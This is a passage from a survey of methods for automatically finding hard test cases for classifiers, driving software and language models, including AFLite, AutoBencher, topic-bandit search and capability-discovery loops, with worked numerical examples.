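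*Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset* combines these measures with the instance-space method. Each point on the map is one example from a single dataset, so a user can see where the difficult examples are.

### Whole datasets as instances

An instance in an instance space can also be an entire dataset. The algorithms are then learning methods, and the performance measure is each method's error rate on the dataset. Researchers built such a space from ten learning methods and 235 datasets, most of them from the UCI repository, a public collection often used to test new classifiers.

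To find useful features, they changed datasets to make them harder or easier to classify. For example, they fitted a plane through the data and relabelled the examples so that each side contained only one class, which makes the dataset easy for a method that separates classes with a plane. Any feature whose value changed strongly as a result was a candidate for measuring that kind of difficulty. They used twelve such tests to help reduce 509 features to ten, including the share of examples that lie on the boundary between classes.

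When an error rate of up to 20% counted as good, the decision-tree method J48 had the largest footprint, covering 63.7% of the map. Quadratic discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each class, had the smallest, at 8.5%. But most methods failed in similar regions, so the collection revealed little about their individual weaknesses. Muñoz and Smith-Miles also say in *Generating custom classification datasets by targeting the instance space* that most UCI datasets are too easy to expose weaknesses unique to one algorithm.

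To remedy this, the program generated new datasets by drawing examples with four attributes from nine bell-shaped clouds, three for each of three classes. Each cloud needs four numbers for its centre and ten for its shape, so the search adjusted 9 × 14 = 126 numbers until the dataset's features approached a target.

One target was Iris, a well-known set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species. Error rates on the imitations differed from those on Iris by 3.0% on average, which suggests that the ten features capture most of what matters for the difficulty of Iris. Other targets were spread across the map. Datasets the same size as Iris ended up far from it, so size alone doesn't determine a dataset's place. The search also missed some targets, perhaps because no dataset of that size can lie there or because the computing budget was too small. The researchers left open whether the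 new datasets separate learning methods any better than the old ones.

### Filtering out the easy examples

Instance hardness can help clean training data by identifying the hardest examples. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", instead removes the easiest ones. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a collection of commonsense puzzles. Earlier filters needed a surplus of generated candidates and retrained a large model in every round, whereas AFLite works on any labelled dataset and retrains only small classifiers.

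Adversarial filtering targets examples that a model can get right for the wrong reason. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, chose the right label 72.0% of the time when it saw only the second sentence. Guessing among the three labels would succeed about a third of the time, so the wording of the second sentence must often give the answer away.

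The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a model on a small random part of the data (10% for SNLI), then set that part aside. Use the model to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the rest. Do this for many random splits.
3. Score each example by the share of its predictions that were correct, counting only the splits in which it was not used for training.
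4. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least a threshold τ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than k examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

Suppose that k = 2 and τ = 0.75, and that four of the examples have these results after 64 splits:

| Example | Predictions | Correct | Score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
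| A | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | removed |
| B | 42 | 33 | 0.79 | removed |
| C | 38 | 19 | 0.50 | kept |
| D | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | kept |

In the next round, the classifiers can no longer learn from A and B, so C's score may change. This repetition helps make the remaining examples harder. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of SNLI examples in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what remained, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

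The table shows percentage accuracy on SNLI before and after filtering. Filtering left about a sixth of the training examples, so the middle column shows the effect of training on a random sample of that size.

| | All data | Random sixth | Filtered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7 | 86.0 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
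| People | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above people to 15.2 points below them. Shortcuts don't explain its whole 30-point drop, because human accuracy also fell by 10.3 points, so the remaining pairs are harder or more ambiguous for people too. Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove examples that are easy for good reasons. It also keeps examples like D, which the classifiers nearly always get wrong, and a wrong label is one possible cause.

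Tests on other data give better evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts. HANS tests whether a model relies on shared words or phrases when judging if one sentence implies another. For example, "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. In one part of HANS, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI, 46.3% after training on a filtered third of it, and 19.6% after training on a random third. On most of the other tests the filtered data made little difference, and on one the score fell from 72.6% to 69.9%.

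The result also depends on which model supplies the numbers in step 1. When an older, weaker model supplied them, RoBERTa's accuracy on the filtered data was 78.9% instead of 62.6%. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examines a version that filters only the evaluation data and raises the concern that this can distort model rankings.

Le Bras and colleagues also applied AFLite to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept 40% of the data. The accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, the best classifier they tested, fell from 84.4% to 63.5%, compared with 78.8% after training on a random 40%. The remaining photographs were more varied and included chickadees in unusual poses and the cocoon of a monarch butterfly. A classifier that fails on the chickadees has probably learned to recognise too narrow a range of them. A failure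 on the cocoon is harder to interpret, because people could reasonably disagree about whether "monarch butterfly" is the right label.

### Natural photographs that fool a model

The most direct way to search for hard images outside an existing dataset is to collect a large pool of new labelled photographs, run a classifier on them and keep those it gets wrong. That classifier scores close to zero on the resulting smaller set, so the evaluator has to test other classifiers on it to learn anything more.

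ImageNet-A is a set of this kind. Le Bras and colleagues report that EfficientNet-B7 classified only 20.6% of it correctly. Training on AFLite's selection of ImageNet photographs gave an accuracy of 10.4%, slightly better than the 8.5% from a random selection of the same size but about half of what training on the full dataset gave.

Pixel changes too small for people to see can also cause classifiers to make mistakes. They show how an attacker could exploit a model by altering an image file, but they don't show which ordinary scenes the model gets wrong.

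Selecting photographs ensures that every failure involves a real scene, but photographs differ in many ways at once. If a classifier fails on a picture of a bus lying on its side in the snow at dusk, the cause could be the bus's position, the snow or the light.

### Scenes from a simulator

A renderer, a program that draws images from a description of a scene, makes it possible to separate such causes. The search can turn the bus by ten degrees and change nothing else, and the object is still known to be a bus. A driving simulator adds movement. The search then varies settings such as the shape of the road, the weather and the speeds of the other vehicles, and returns a list of scenarios in which the car crashes or leaves its lane.

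A typical search for difficult roads represents each road as a series of points. The simulator builds the road, and the driving software steers a car along it. The search then measures how far the car strayed from its lane, keeps the roads where it strayed furthest, and varies them. Because each simulation is slow, some searches first use a fast statistical model to predict which scenarios are worth running.

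In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2023) applied instance space analysis to the results of such tests. Their larger set contained 28,946 scenarios for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, on simulated roads in San Francisco. In 12,930 of them (45%), the result was classed as unsafe because the car crashed or came too close to something. This percentage describes the test suite and doesn't measure how often the software would crash in ordinary traffic.

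The method reduced 61 features to ten, including the car's initial speed and braking, the state of the traffic light and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Combinations of these features were more informative than the features separately. Hard braking tended to be unsafe when the light was green or there was no light, but safe when it was red. Neelofar and Aleti attribute this to the vehicles behind the car, which have slowed or stopped at a red light but are otherwise moving at full speed.

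This example also shows why a simulator search needs a validity constraint. If the program controlling the vehicle behind never brakes, the driving software may be unable to avoid a collision. The scenario should count against the software only if a competent driver could have prevented the collision.

The smaller set tested whether a simulated car could stay in its lane on difficult roads. Of 15 features, the method kept three: the typical angle of the turns, the number of right turns and the length of the road. The car failed more often on roads with more right turns, but this may partly reflect the number of turns in general, since the method discards features that are closely correlated with one another.

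Neelofar and Aleti then trained five kinds of classifier to predict from the chosen features whether a scenario would be unsafe. The table gives each classifier's F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms.

| Test | Chosen features | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo | 0.80–0.87 | 0.68–0.78 |
| Lane keeping | 0.77–0.82 | 0.62–0.68 |

The lane-keeping result is more convincing than the Apollo result, although its scores are lower. The lane-keeping classifiers learned from 1,294 roads made by one search program and made predictions for 514 roads made by another, while the Apollo scenarios for training and testing came from the same suite. One Apollo feature, the distance to the nearest obstacle, is also close to the definition of the outcome. If that distance comes from the run itself, a small value nearly means that the car came too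 close.

The Apollo scenarios covered 32.7% of the area within the estimated boundary of the map, and the lane-keeping roads covered 50.0%. These figures help in choosing where to test next, but they do not measure the share of all driving situations covered, because the boundary depends on the chosen features and their range in the tests.

Testers can also use a simulator to look for the point at which a system begins to fail. Neelofar and Aleti describe DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of nearly identical scenarios, one safe and one unsafe. It then measures how far these pairs are from an ordinary scenario that the system should handle. A larger distance means that the system tolerates more change.

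### Proposing a failure and finding photographs of it

Some newer methods use generative models to choose what kinds of image to test, then search for real photographs that match. They look for groups of related failures, which make it easier to see what a model is getting wrong. In AdaVision, a language model suggests kinds of scene that might cause errors, a retrieval program fetches matching photographs, and a person marks the tested model's mistakes, which guide the next suggestions.

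*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) automates the whole process of finding object hallucinations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An object hallucination occurs when a model reports an object that isn't in the picture. The search takes a model and the name of an object as input. In the main version, an image generator produces realistic pictures that lead the model to report the object when it isn't there. The search then uses these pictures to find similar real photographs, and returns groups of photographs that show similar scenes and cause the same hallucination.

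The generated picture serves only to find similar real photographs. A model might fail on the generated picture because of a flaw that photographs don't have. If the model also fails on dozens of similar photographs, that flaw can't explain the failures.

Augustin and colleagues searched for photographs that made three models, PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, hallucinate any of 380 kinds of object. They found more than 19,000 groups of such photographs, containing 950,000 in total. Training PaliGemma further on the photographs that had made it hallucinate reduced its hallucinations.

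These totals show that the errors are systematic, but they do not give an error rate. The validity constraint, that the object is absent, is also hard to enforce at this scale. People can't inspect 950,000 photographs, and any program used instead will sometimes miss a small or half-hidden object.

All three models are now old, and newer ones may not produce the same hallucinations. But vision remains a weak point, since it accounted for most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues recorded on Humanity's First Exam.

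### Programs that generate reasoning problems

Disputes over labels disappear if a program can derive every answer from fixed rules. *Project Auto-World* (2026) uses automated search in such a setting to look for problems about family relations that are hard for a trained neural network. Suppose that Bob is the parent of Dave and John, that Dave is male and has no sisters, and that John is the parent of Alice. Then Bob has no daughters, so John is male and is Alice's father. This problem is difficult because the solver needs a fact about Dave, who isn't on the chain of relations from John to Alice.

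The target was an Edge Transformer, a network designed for reasoning about relations. The researchers first trained it on 6,000 problems from NoRA, an existing benchmark with 292 rules about families. They capped each new problem at eight people so that the search couldn't succeed just by enlarging the family.

The search used a version of FunSearch, the method that produced the bin-packing instances. It evolved *priority functions*, short programs that score the facts that could be added next to an unfinished family. At each step, the generator drew 20 possible facts at random and added the one with the highest score. To make a new priority function, a language model read two earlier ones and tried to write a better one.

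The difficulty measure used eight generated families:

d = 1 − average over the families of (the lowest probability that the network gave to any true relation)

If the lowest probabilities in two families are 0.1 and 0.3, for example, their average is 0.2 and d is 0.8. After every 800 attempts to write a better function, the researchers retrained the network with problems from the best function and began another round.

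This measure is biased toward families in which many relations hold. If the network had a 5% chance of badly misjudging each relation, independently of the others, a family with 20 relations would have a 64% chance of containing at least one such error, and a family with 60 would have a 95% chance. The evolved problems did contain more relations per pair of people than the original ones. The final accuracy figures have a similar bias, because an answer counts as correct only if it lists every relation between two people and no others. Limiting the number of people therefore didn't fully control for size.

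The researchers also tried two other kinds of searcher, both using Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. In the first, Claude wrote problem generators in conversation, without seeing the network's results. In the second, Claude worked as an agent that wrote one priority function per round, studied how the network had done and tried again. Each kind of searcher produced problems that were hard for networks trained on problems from the others. Networks trained on problems from one of Claude's conversational generators got 92% to 99% right on new problems from the same generator, but only 1% to 25% on the evolved problems.

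To make a stronger target, the researchers trained a network, SuperET, on combined problems from 13 sources. They then ran the evolutionary search against it and retrained it as before. The table shows how often this network and others gave exactly the right answer.

| Training problems | Evolved problems | Agent's problems | Problems evolved against SuperET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved (four runs) | 50–68% | 3–4% | 45–47% |
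| Agent's | 9–13% | 15% | 11% |
| SuperET's, with later rounds | 86–87% | 57% | 70% |

With broader training, the same type of network went from solving about half of the evolved problems to solving 86% of them, so the earlier failures were not a fixed limit of the design. Diversity may not be the only reason for the improvement, because SuperET also had more training problems. It began with 16,900 and had about 31,000 by the later rounds, while the other networks had 6,000. The four evolutionary runs also produced similar problems, which made it easier to do well on all of them.

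The agent's problems were the hardest for every network except the one trained on them, and training on them helped least. *Project Auto-World* attributes this to a lack of variety. A generator can therefore produce problems that are very hard for a network but make poor training data.

The team also asked whether the searches had found new kinds of difficulty. They tried to predict the network's failures from three known measures: the number of reasoning steps, the number of given facts outside the reasoning chain, and the ratio of steps to people. Their score for the unexplained failures is 0 if these measures predict every failure and 1 if they predict no better than the average failure rate. For a network trained on evolved problems, the score was 0.84 on evolved problems and about 0.6 on NoRA's own tests. But the score on evolved problems ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 across networks, so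 how new the difficulty appears depends on the network as well as the problems.

The researchers examined the failures and noticed a pattern that the known measures had missed. Some solutions depend on an off-chain fact that the solver must infer, such as that a person is female. The existing count included only off-chain facts stated in the problem, so it could be zero for these cases. Adding a count of the inferred facts helped predict failures more accurately for every network they tested. This is the most useful result of the search, because anyone can generate problems with more or fewer inferred facts and measure the effect directly.

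Fixed rules guarantee that the answer follows from the facts, but not that the facts make sense. Two of Claude's general generators produced impossible families that NoRA's constraints failed to exclude, and the researchers dropped them from the comparison. They also had Claude write the rules for a second world, Iron Coast. There, networks trained on problems from one evolutionary run solved 25% to 48% of the problems from other runs. The researchers did not test whether a priority function evolved for one world produces hard problems in another, so some functions may only exploit peculiarities of the family rules.

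## Searching for topics on which language models fail

Unlike family puzzles, most questions that people ask a language model have no fixed rules that determine the answer, and a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Several searches therefore look for hard topics instead of single hard questions. In the general formula, x becomes a topic, such as mass production, and d(x; M) becomes the model's average error on questions about it. An evaluator can draw as many new questions from a topic as needed, and so can check a high error rate on questions that were not used in the search.

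### AutoBencher's objective

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, gave an early design. The searcher is a language model, GPT-4 Turbo. It proposes a short description of a dataset, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", and writes questions and answers to fit. If v is the list of accuracies that a group of models gets on the dataset, then

difficulty = 1 − max(v)

separability = average of |v − mean(v)|

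novelty = 1 − rank correlation between v and v̂

where v̂ is the best prediction of v that a linear regression can make from the same models' accuracies on older datasets. The search looks for the description that maximises

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

Suppose four models scored 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on an older dataset, and 60%, 30%, 50% and 40% on the new one. The best model gets 40% of the new dataset wrong, so the difficulty is 0.4. The new scores differ from their mean of 45% by 10 points on average, so the separability is 0.1. The regression predicts that the models will rank in the same order as before. That order has a rank correlation of 0.4 with the new one, so the novelty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Separability has a weight of 10, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 + 10 × 0.1 = 2.0.

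Separability steers the search away from topics that every model fails completely, and novelty rewards topics that rank the models differently than existing benchmarks do. Li and colleagues wanted novelty because MMLU ranked models almost the same way as older benchmarks.

The objective has one constraint, *salience*, which means that the topic has to matter. A knowledge topic counted as salient if its Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views. For mathematics, people judged which topics were salient.

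### Questions harder than the searcher could answer

A language model asked to name difficult topics tends to name well-known ones, so AutoBencher feeds results back to it. In each round, GPT-4 Turbo is given the topic descriptions it has already tried and the target model's accuracy on each (say, 0.9 for important events in the Second World War and 0.7 for the history of science). It then proposes five more topics that should be harder. The program drops those that aren't salient, has GPT-4 Turbo write 50 questions on each of the rest, tests the target model on them, and adds its accuracy on each topic to the list.

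After eight rounds, all 17 models answer the questions, because novelty and separability can't be computed from one model's answers. GPT-4 Turbo then writes 300 to 500 new questions for the description with the highest total. This matters because that description was the best of about 20, each judged on 50 questions, so part of its score will be due to luck.

A model that writes questions from memory can hardly write questions it can't answer. To solve this problem, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo information that the tested models didn't have. For knowledge questions, GPT-4 Turbo read Wikipedia articles, and for mathematics it wrote Python code and used the output as the answer. When it wrote economics questions without the articles, the best models answered every question correctly and the median model got 95% right.

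The table shows the difficulty of the resulting datasets, which is the error rate of the best model.

| Domain | Existing datasets | AutoBencher without past accuracies | AutoBencher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 0.103 | 0.257 | 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.206 | 0.321 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.475 |
| Mathematics | 0.386 | not given | 0.514 |

A good part of the gain comes from the feedback, and without it the search did worse in science than the existing datasets. The mathematics figure needs careful interpretation because the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Li and colleagues state that difficulty rose in every domain, but their table lists the multilingual dataset as far easier than the existing one (0.113 against 0.606), so the statement or the table must be wrong.

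The models tested are now long out of date, but the most striking finding at the time was how much some of their rankings changed between existing datasets and a topic found by the search. Gemini Pro had an average rank of 6 on the existing economics datasets but came 16th on Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5, a much smaller model, rose from 8th to 2nd. The search had selected for such reversals, so finding some is no surprise, but they don't look like sampling noise. When GPT-4 Turbo generated the questions three times, the models' accuracies on the three sets had correlations of at least 0.96.

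Paid annotators and computer science students checked the answers and found about 5% of them wrong, ranging from 3% in mathematics to 7.2% in history. Even if the best model failed every history question with a wrong answer key, those questions would account for only about a sixth of its errors.

Annotators also rated the importance of the economics questions, and AutoBencher's scored slightly higher on average than MMLU's. But they rated 10% of AutoBencher's questions as having no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's. The salience constraint applies only to the topic, not to each question, and a widely read article can contain many details that few people need. For example, one question on the Permian extinction, whose article had 1.6 million views, asks how far the ratio of two carbon isotopes in buried organic matter fell below normal.

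AutoBencher finds a hard topic, but not necessarily the hardest one. When GPT-4 Turbo's proposals were more random, the economics search returned trade disputes about rare-earth elements instead of Fordism, and the two topics were about as difficult. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran the search instead, the difficulty rose from 0.321 to 0.591.

### Topics as arms of a bandit

The Google search described earlier fixes the list of topics in advance, so it is possible to check how close the search came to the hardest ones. Xu and colleagues started from science, business, law, education and culture. A language model split each into five subtopics, split those again, and so on for five levels. Business, for example, led to finance, and finance to corporate finance. Each topic's name had to make sense as a Google query on its own.

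To sample a topic, a language model searches Google for it and extracts passages of 20 to 40 words from the results, each with its web address. Using real text from the web means the passages aren't limited to what the model learned in training. Three systems (Google Translate, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3) then translate each passage from English into Czech, Chinese, German and Ukrainian. Gemini 2.5 Pro rates each translation from 0 to 100, and the passage's difficulty is 100 minus the average rating. Because Gemini rates its own translations along with the others, Xu and colleagues also checked the results with an unrelated metric.

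Each sample costs money, so the search has to decide which topic to sample next. The rule that worked best is called *epsilon-greedy*:

1. With probability ε, sample a topic that the search has never tried.
2. Otherwise, sample the topic with the highest average difficulty so far, leaving out any that have reached a cap of c samples.

Suppose topics A, B and C score 40, 25 and 10 on their first passages. The search returns to A, whose second passage scores 6, so A's average falls to 23. B now leads and gets the next sample. A topic that looked hard by luck therefore loses its place quickly. A topic that looked easy by luck takes longer to correct, because the search doesn't return to C while other topics have higher averages. The cap helps by eventually forcing the search to move down the list. Without a cap, a purely greedy search got stuck on topics that were hard but not the hardest.

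Random sampling has no such correction. After 6,000 samples, the ten topics that looked hardest under random sampling had an average score of 35.8, but their true average was 16.6. Most had looked hard because of one or two unlucky passages. The ten topics from the epsilon-greedy search had a true average of 24.0, close to the 24.6 of the ten hardest topics on the list. The search's estimate was also 24.0, but this agreement is probably less impressive than it looks, because there were at most 25 passages per topic and the search had likely used nearly all of them for its leading topics.

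Xu and colleagues report that the search explored only 6% of the space, which refers to possible samples, not topics. The search needed about 4,500 samples, while using all 25 passages for every topic would have taken about 75,000. With ε set to 0.7, about 3,150 of the 4,500 samples would go to untried topics, which is enough to test nearly every topic once, so the search saves samples by not returning to topics that seem easy.

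Of the $104 the search cost in the earlier comparison, $87 went on web queries, $15 on rating the translations and $2 on producing them. The method also worked on factual questions, where it came close to finding the hardest domains after sampling about 13,000 of 130,000 subtopics.

### The hardest topics were legal

The table compares the five hardest topics with the hardest parts of existing translation tests: WMT, an annual competition, and FLORES, a standard benchmark.

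| Texts | Difficulty | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prison vs. jail | 39.5 | 29 |
| Leasehold estates | 29.6 | 32 |
| Future interests in property | 29.5 | 34 |
| Removal from state to federal court | 21.2 | 30 |
| Victim impact statements | 21.0 | 34 |
| WMT 2025, speech | 17.3 | 145 |
| WMT 2025, news | 14.3 | 95 |
| WMT 2024, social media | 10.1 | 16 |
| FLORES, disasters | 4.7 | 18 |

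Short passages ranked as the most difficult, even though longer texts tend to be harder. A difficulty of 40 corresponds to a rating of 60, which the judge's instructions define as fair, with some inaccuracies.

This comparison favours the search because it sets the hardest of some 3,200 topics against ordinary test categories. Xu and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only the 25 hardest sentences from each existing category. It showed that existing tests also contain very hard sentences, although someone has to find them. The sentences from WMT 2024's social media texts had a difficulty of 39.9, about the same as prison vs. jail, and those from WMT 2025's speech and news had difficulties of 25.6 and 23.9, above the last two topics in the table.

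In the United States, a jail holds people for short periods and a prison for long ones, but one Czech translation used the same word for both in a passage explaining the difference. A German translation rendered the removal of a case to federal court as a deportation, and a Chinese one rendered the offence of battery as an electric battery. These mistakes suggest that "law" is too broad a name for the weakness. The passages define technical terms that look like everyday words or have no exact counterpart in the other language, and texts on plumbing or chess might also define such terms.

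### Why more topics add so little

A longer list of topics should contain harder ones, but the gain is small. If the average difficulties of topics follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then for large n the hardest of n topics has a difficulty of roughly

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

The square root of a logarithm grows slowly. Its value is 4.0 for 3,200 topics and 5.3 for a million, so searching about 300 times as many topics moves the hardest one only about 30% further from the mean. This happens because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster. About one topic in 740 lies more than three standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five.

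In simulations based on the measured difficulties, Xu and colleagues found that searching ten times as many topics raised the difficulty of the hardest ones by about five points. The search still needed about 1.5 samples per topic, so the total number of samples also grew about tenfold. The simulations assume that new topics resemble the old ones. Topics from a new kind of branch could be much harder than the simulations predict, while splitting "leasehold estates" into ten narrower topics would probably add less difficulty than predicted.

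### Looking for variety instead of difficulty

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, changed the goal of the loop from difficulty to novelty. In their system, ACD, a "scientist" model reads a few randomly chosen earlier tasks and writes a new one as a Python program, with instructions and a scoring method. The system compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive, and the scientist keeps it only if it is "interestingly new". The "subject" model then attempts it several times, and the archive records the result whether the subject succeeds or fails. The method resembles the novelty search that produced varied knapsack instances, but uses a language model's judgement of novelty instead of a measured distance.

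With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts gave 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at about $0.10 each. One failure came from a request to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o did the first two but left "dog" unchanged. About one proposal in five was still new at the end, so the list was far from complete.

People judged 92.2% of the tasks valid, and the automatic scores agreed fairly well with human scores (an F1 score of 0.86), though less well on very difficult tasks. Flawed tasks and answers can still be accepted, as in one of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from three views, but the front view implies a height of 7 units and the side view gives 5. Its answer, a pyramid that is both 3 and 5 units high, counted as correct.

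When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the number of new tasks rose to 2,873. Many were on topics that GPT-4o had not proposed, such as biology inspired by quantum physics and languages for imaginary species. Because the subject was unchanged, the extra breadth came from the new scientist. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists together.

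*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model splits a domain into capabilities and writes tasks for each. The system places the capabilities on a map by the meaning of their descriptions, estimates the target model's score across the whole map, and next tests the capability that should improve the estimate most. The aim is to identify both strong and weak areas, so the search is not designed to keep returning to the weakest one.

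### Following errors through an encyclopedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia instead of named topics. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions on 40 random paragraphs, and the target model answers them. The program takes the paragraphs on which the target got more than half the questions wrong, retrieves others with similar meaning, and tests 40 of those. It abandons any chain of similar paragraphs that stops producing errors.

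On equal numbers of questions, the models' average error rate was 38% with Song and colleagues' method and 30% with AutoBencher. This seems a fair comparison of how well each method finds errors, but their objective has no salience constraint, so some of the advantage may come from obscure paragraphs. They also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as ACD on the same budget. That ratio is weak evidence about which search is better, because it compares paragraphs with failed tasks and ACD was not searching for failures.

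Five students checked 1,000 of the questions and found that every answer was correct and in the paragraph. A question can meet both conditions and still be unclear to someone who hasn't seen the paragraph.

The method works only if errors cluster among similar texts. Xu and colleagues tried a version of their bandit that estimated a topic's difficulty from its neighbours, but it did no better than the plain rule. They judged similarity by shared keywords, which is much cruder than comparing the meaning of whole paragraphs, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

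### Newer loops: failure modes and kinds of reasoning

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from questions in an existing benchmark and builds a tree of new ones, choosing between two kinds of step. A "macro" step shows the question-writing model a sample of what the search has covered and asks for a question on a different subject. A "micro" step makes small changes to a question that has led to failures. The question-writing model can use web search and run code to establish the correct answer. The program then groups the failures by both the question and the kind of mistake, and a language model describes each group by comparing its failures with the most similar questions that the target model got right.

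When the search started from MMLU, the 12 models tested failed between 36% and 86% of the generated questions. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the search produced 10 groups of failures and existing benchmarks produced 4, although the total number of failures in the groups was similar (108 and 121). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign of finer and more varied weaknesses. Some of the difference may come from the method, though, because micro steps produce near-identical questions that form small, tight groups. Between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group.

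Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, searched over kinds of reasoning instead of subjects. Their targets were assistants that answer questions about the transcript of a meeting. The arms of the bandit are *cognitive demands*, such as remembering who said something or listing every item of a certain type. After N questions in total, of which k tested a given demand, that demand gets the score

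(share of its questions that exposed a failure) + √(ln N / k)

with half credit for near misses. The second term is a bonus for demands that the search has rarely tried. Suppose N = 100. A demand with 12 failures in 40 questions scores 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64, and one with 2 failures in 10 scores 0.20 + 0.68 = 0.88. The second therefore looks more attractive, although its failure rate so far is lower.

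The system also limits the information each part receives. The planner that chooses demands receives the scores but never the transcript, so that its choices don't center on some memorable detail of the meeting. A second model writes the questions from the transcript. The judge receives only the transcript, the question and the answer, with no indication that the planner predicted a failure.

The search's questions exposed a failure 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for random questions. Over the full set of 20 transcripts, the rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.2-chat and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Over 60% of the failures were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities or statements credited to the wrong speaker. These errors can occur in a meeting about anything, so a search based on a list of subjects would not have revealed the patterns. In a separate test, 85% of the answers the judge flagged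 were faulty, but that test included many deliberately flawed answers. Most answers in the search are sound, so false alarms could make up a larger share of those flagged.

### Who chooses the topics

Each of these searches depends on someone's judgment of what is worth asking. AutoBencher uses page views, which measure what people look up, but a rule about drug doses may matter a great deal to the few who need it. In Xu and colleagues' tree, the researchers chose the five starting categories and a language model generated the four levels below them. ACD relies on the scientist's sense of what is interesting. A threshold or a prompt usefully makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to justify it.

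Examining a model's internal activity is one way to find topics that nobody thought to name. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many thousands of concepts, each with a short label. They measured how strongly each concept was active on the questions of ten benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, 314 concepts were almost never active on any of the benchmarks, including one for regulatory compliance and one for explaining why the assistant needs more information. A searcher could take new topics from such a list.

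The same method scores performance on each concept by averaging the model's results, with more weight on questions where the concept is active. Bohacek and colleagues point out that a low score may mean only that the concept tends to appear in hard questions. They also note that the method can't find gaps in subjects for which the model has no concept, and these may be the subjects it knows least about.

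Some failures don't belong to any topic. Llama 3.3's trouble with renamed variables and BgGPT's tendency to always answer "yes" would add a little error to every topic, so none would stand out. Averaging can also hide a serious failure within a topic. If one passage in 25 gets the worst possible translation and the other 24 are translated perfectly, the topic's difficulty is 4, about the same as that of the politics texts in FLORES, and the search moves on to other topics.

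## Rewriting questions to make them harder

Searching over topics requires writing every question and establishing its answer. Editing an existing question can save part of that work. In the general formula, X then becomes the set of possible rewrites of one question.

Some rewrites are meant to preserve the answer, so they can reuse the old answer key and are valid only if the answer hasn't changed. Others create a new problem, and someone has to establish its answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses both approaches. Six of its seven kinds of rewrite, including rephrasing and added typos, keep the original answer. The seventh inserts a premise that makes the problem contradict itself, so the only correct response is that the problem can't be solved.

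Edits that preserve a question's correct answer are older than today's language models. In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Later methods such as SEARs and TextAttack searched for rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a model's answer.

### A fair rewrite and an unfair one

Suppose a searcher starts from a simple question about a bakery.

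| Version | Text | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A bakery sold 400 loaves in March and 500 in April. By what percentage did monthly loaf sales change? | Up 25% |
| Fair rewrite | A bakery's two shops sold 150 and 250 loaves in March. In April they sold 500 loaves between them, and 90 cakes. By what percentage did monthly loaf sales change? | Up 25% |
| Unfair rewrite | A bakery opened in March and sold 400 loaves that month. By the end of April, its total had reached 500. By what percentage did monthly loaf sales change? | Down 75% |

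The fair rewrite adds a step and an irrelevant number. The unfair one swaps the two monthly figures, so that sales fall to 100 loaves in April, but keeps the old answer, "up 25%". A model that reads the question carefully is therefore marked wrong, while one that misses the change is marked right. The search counts this as a success because a good model's score has dropped.

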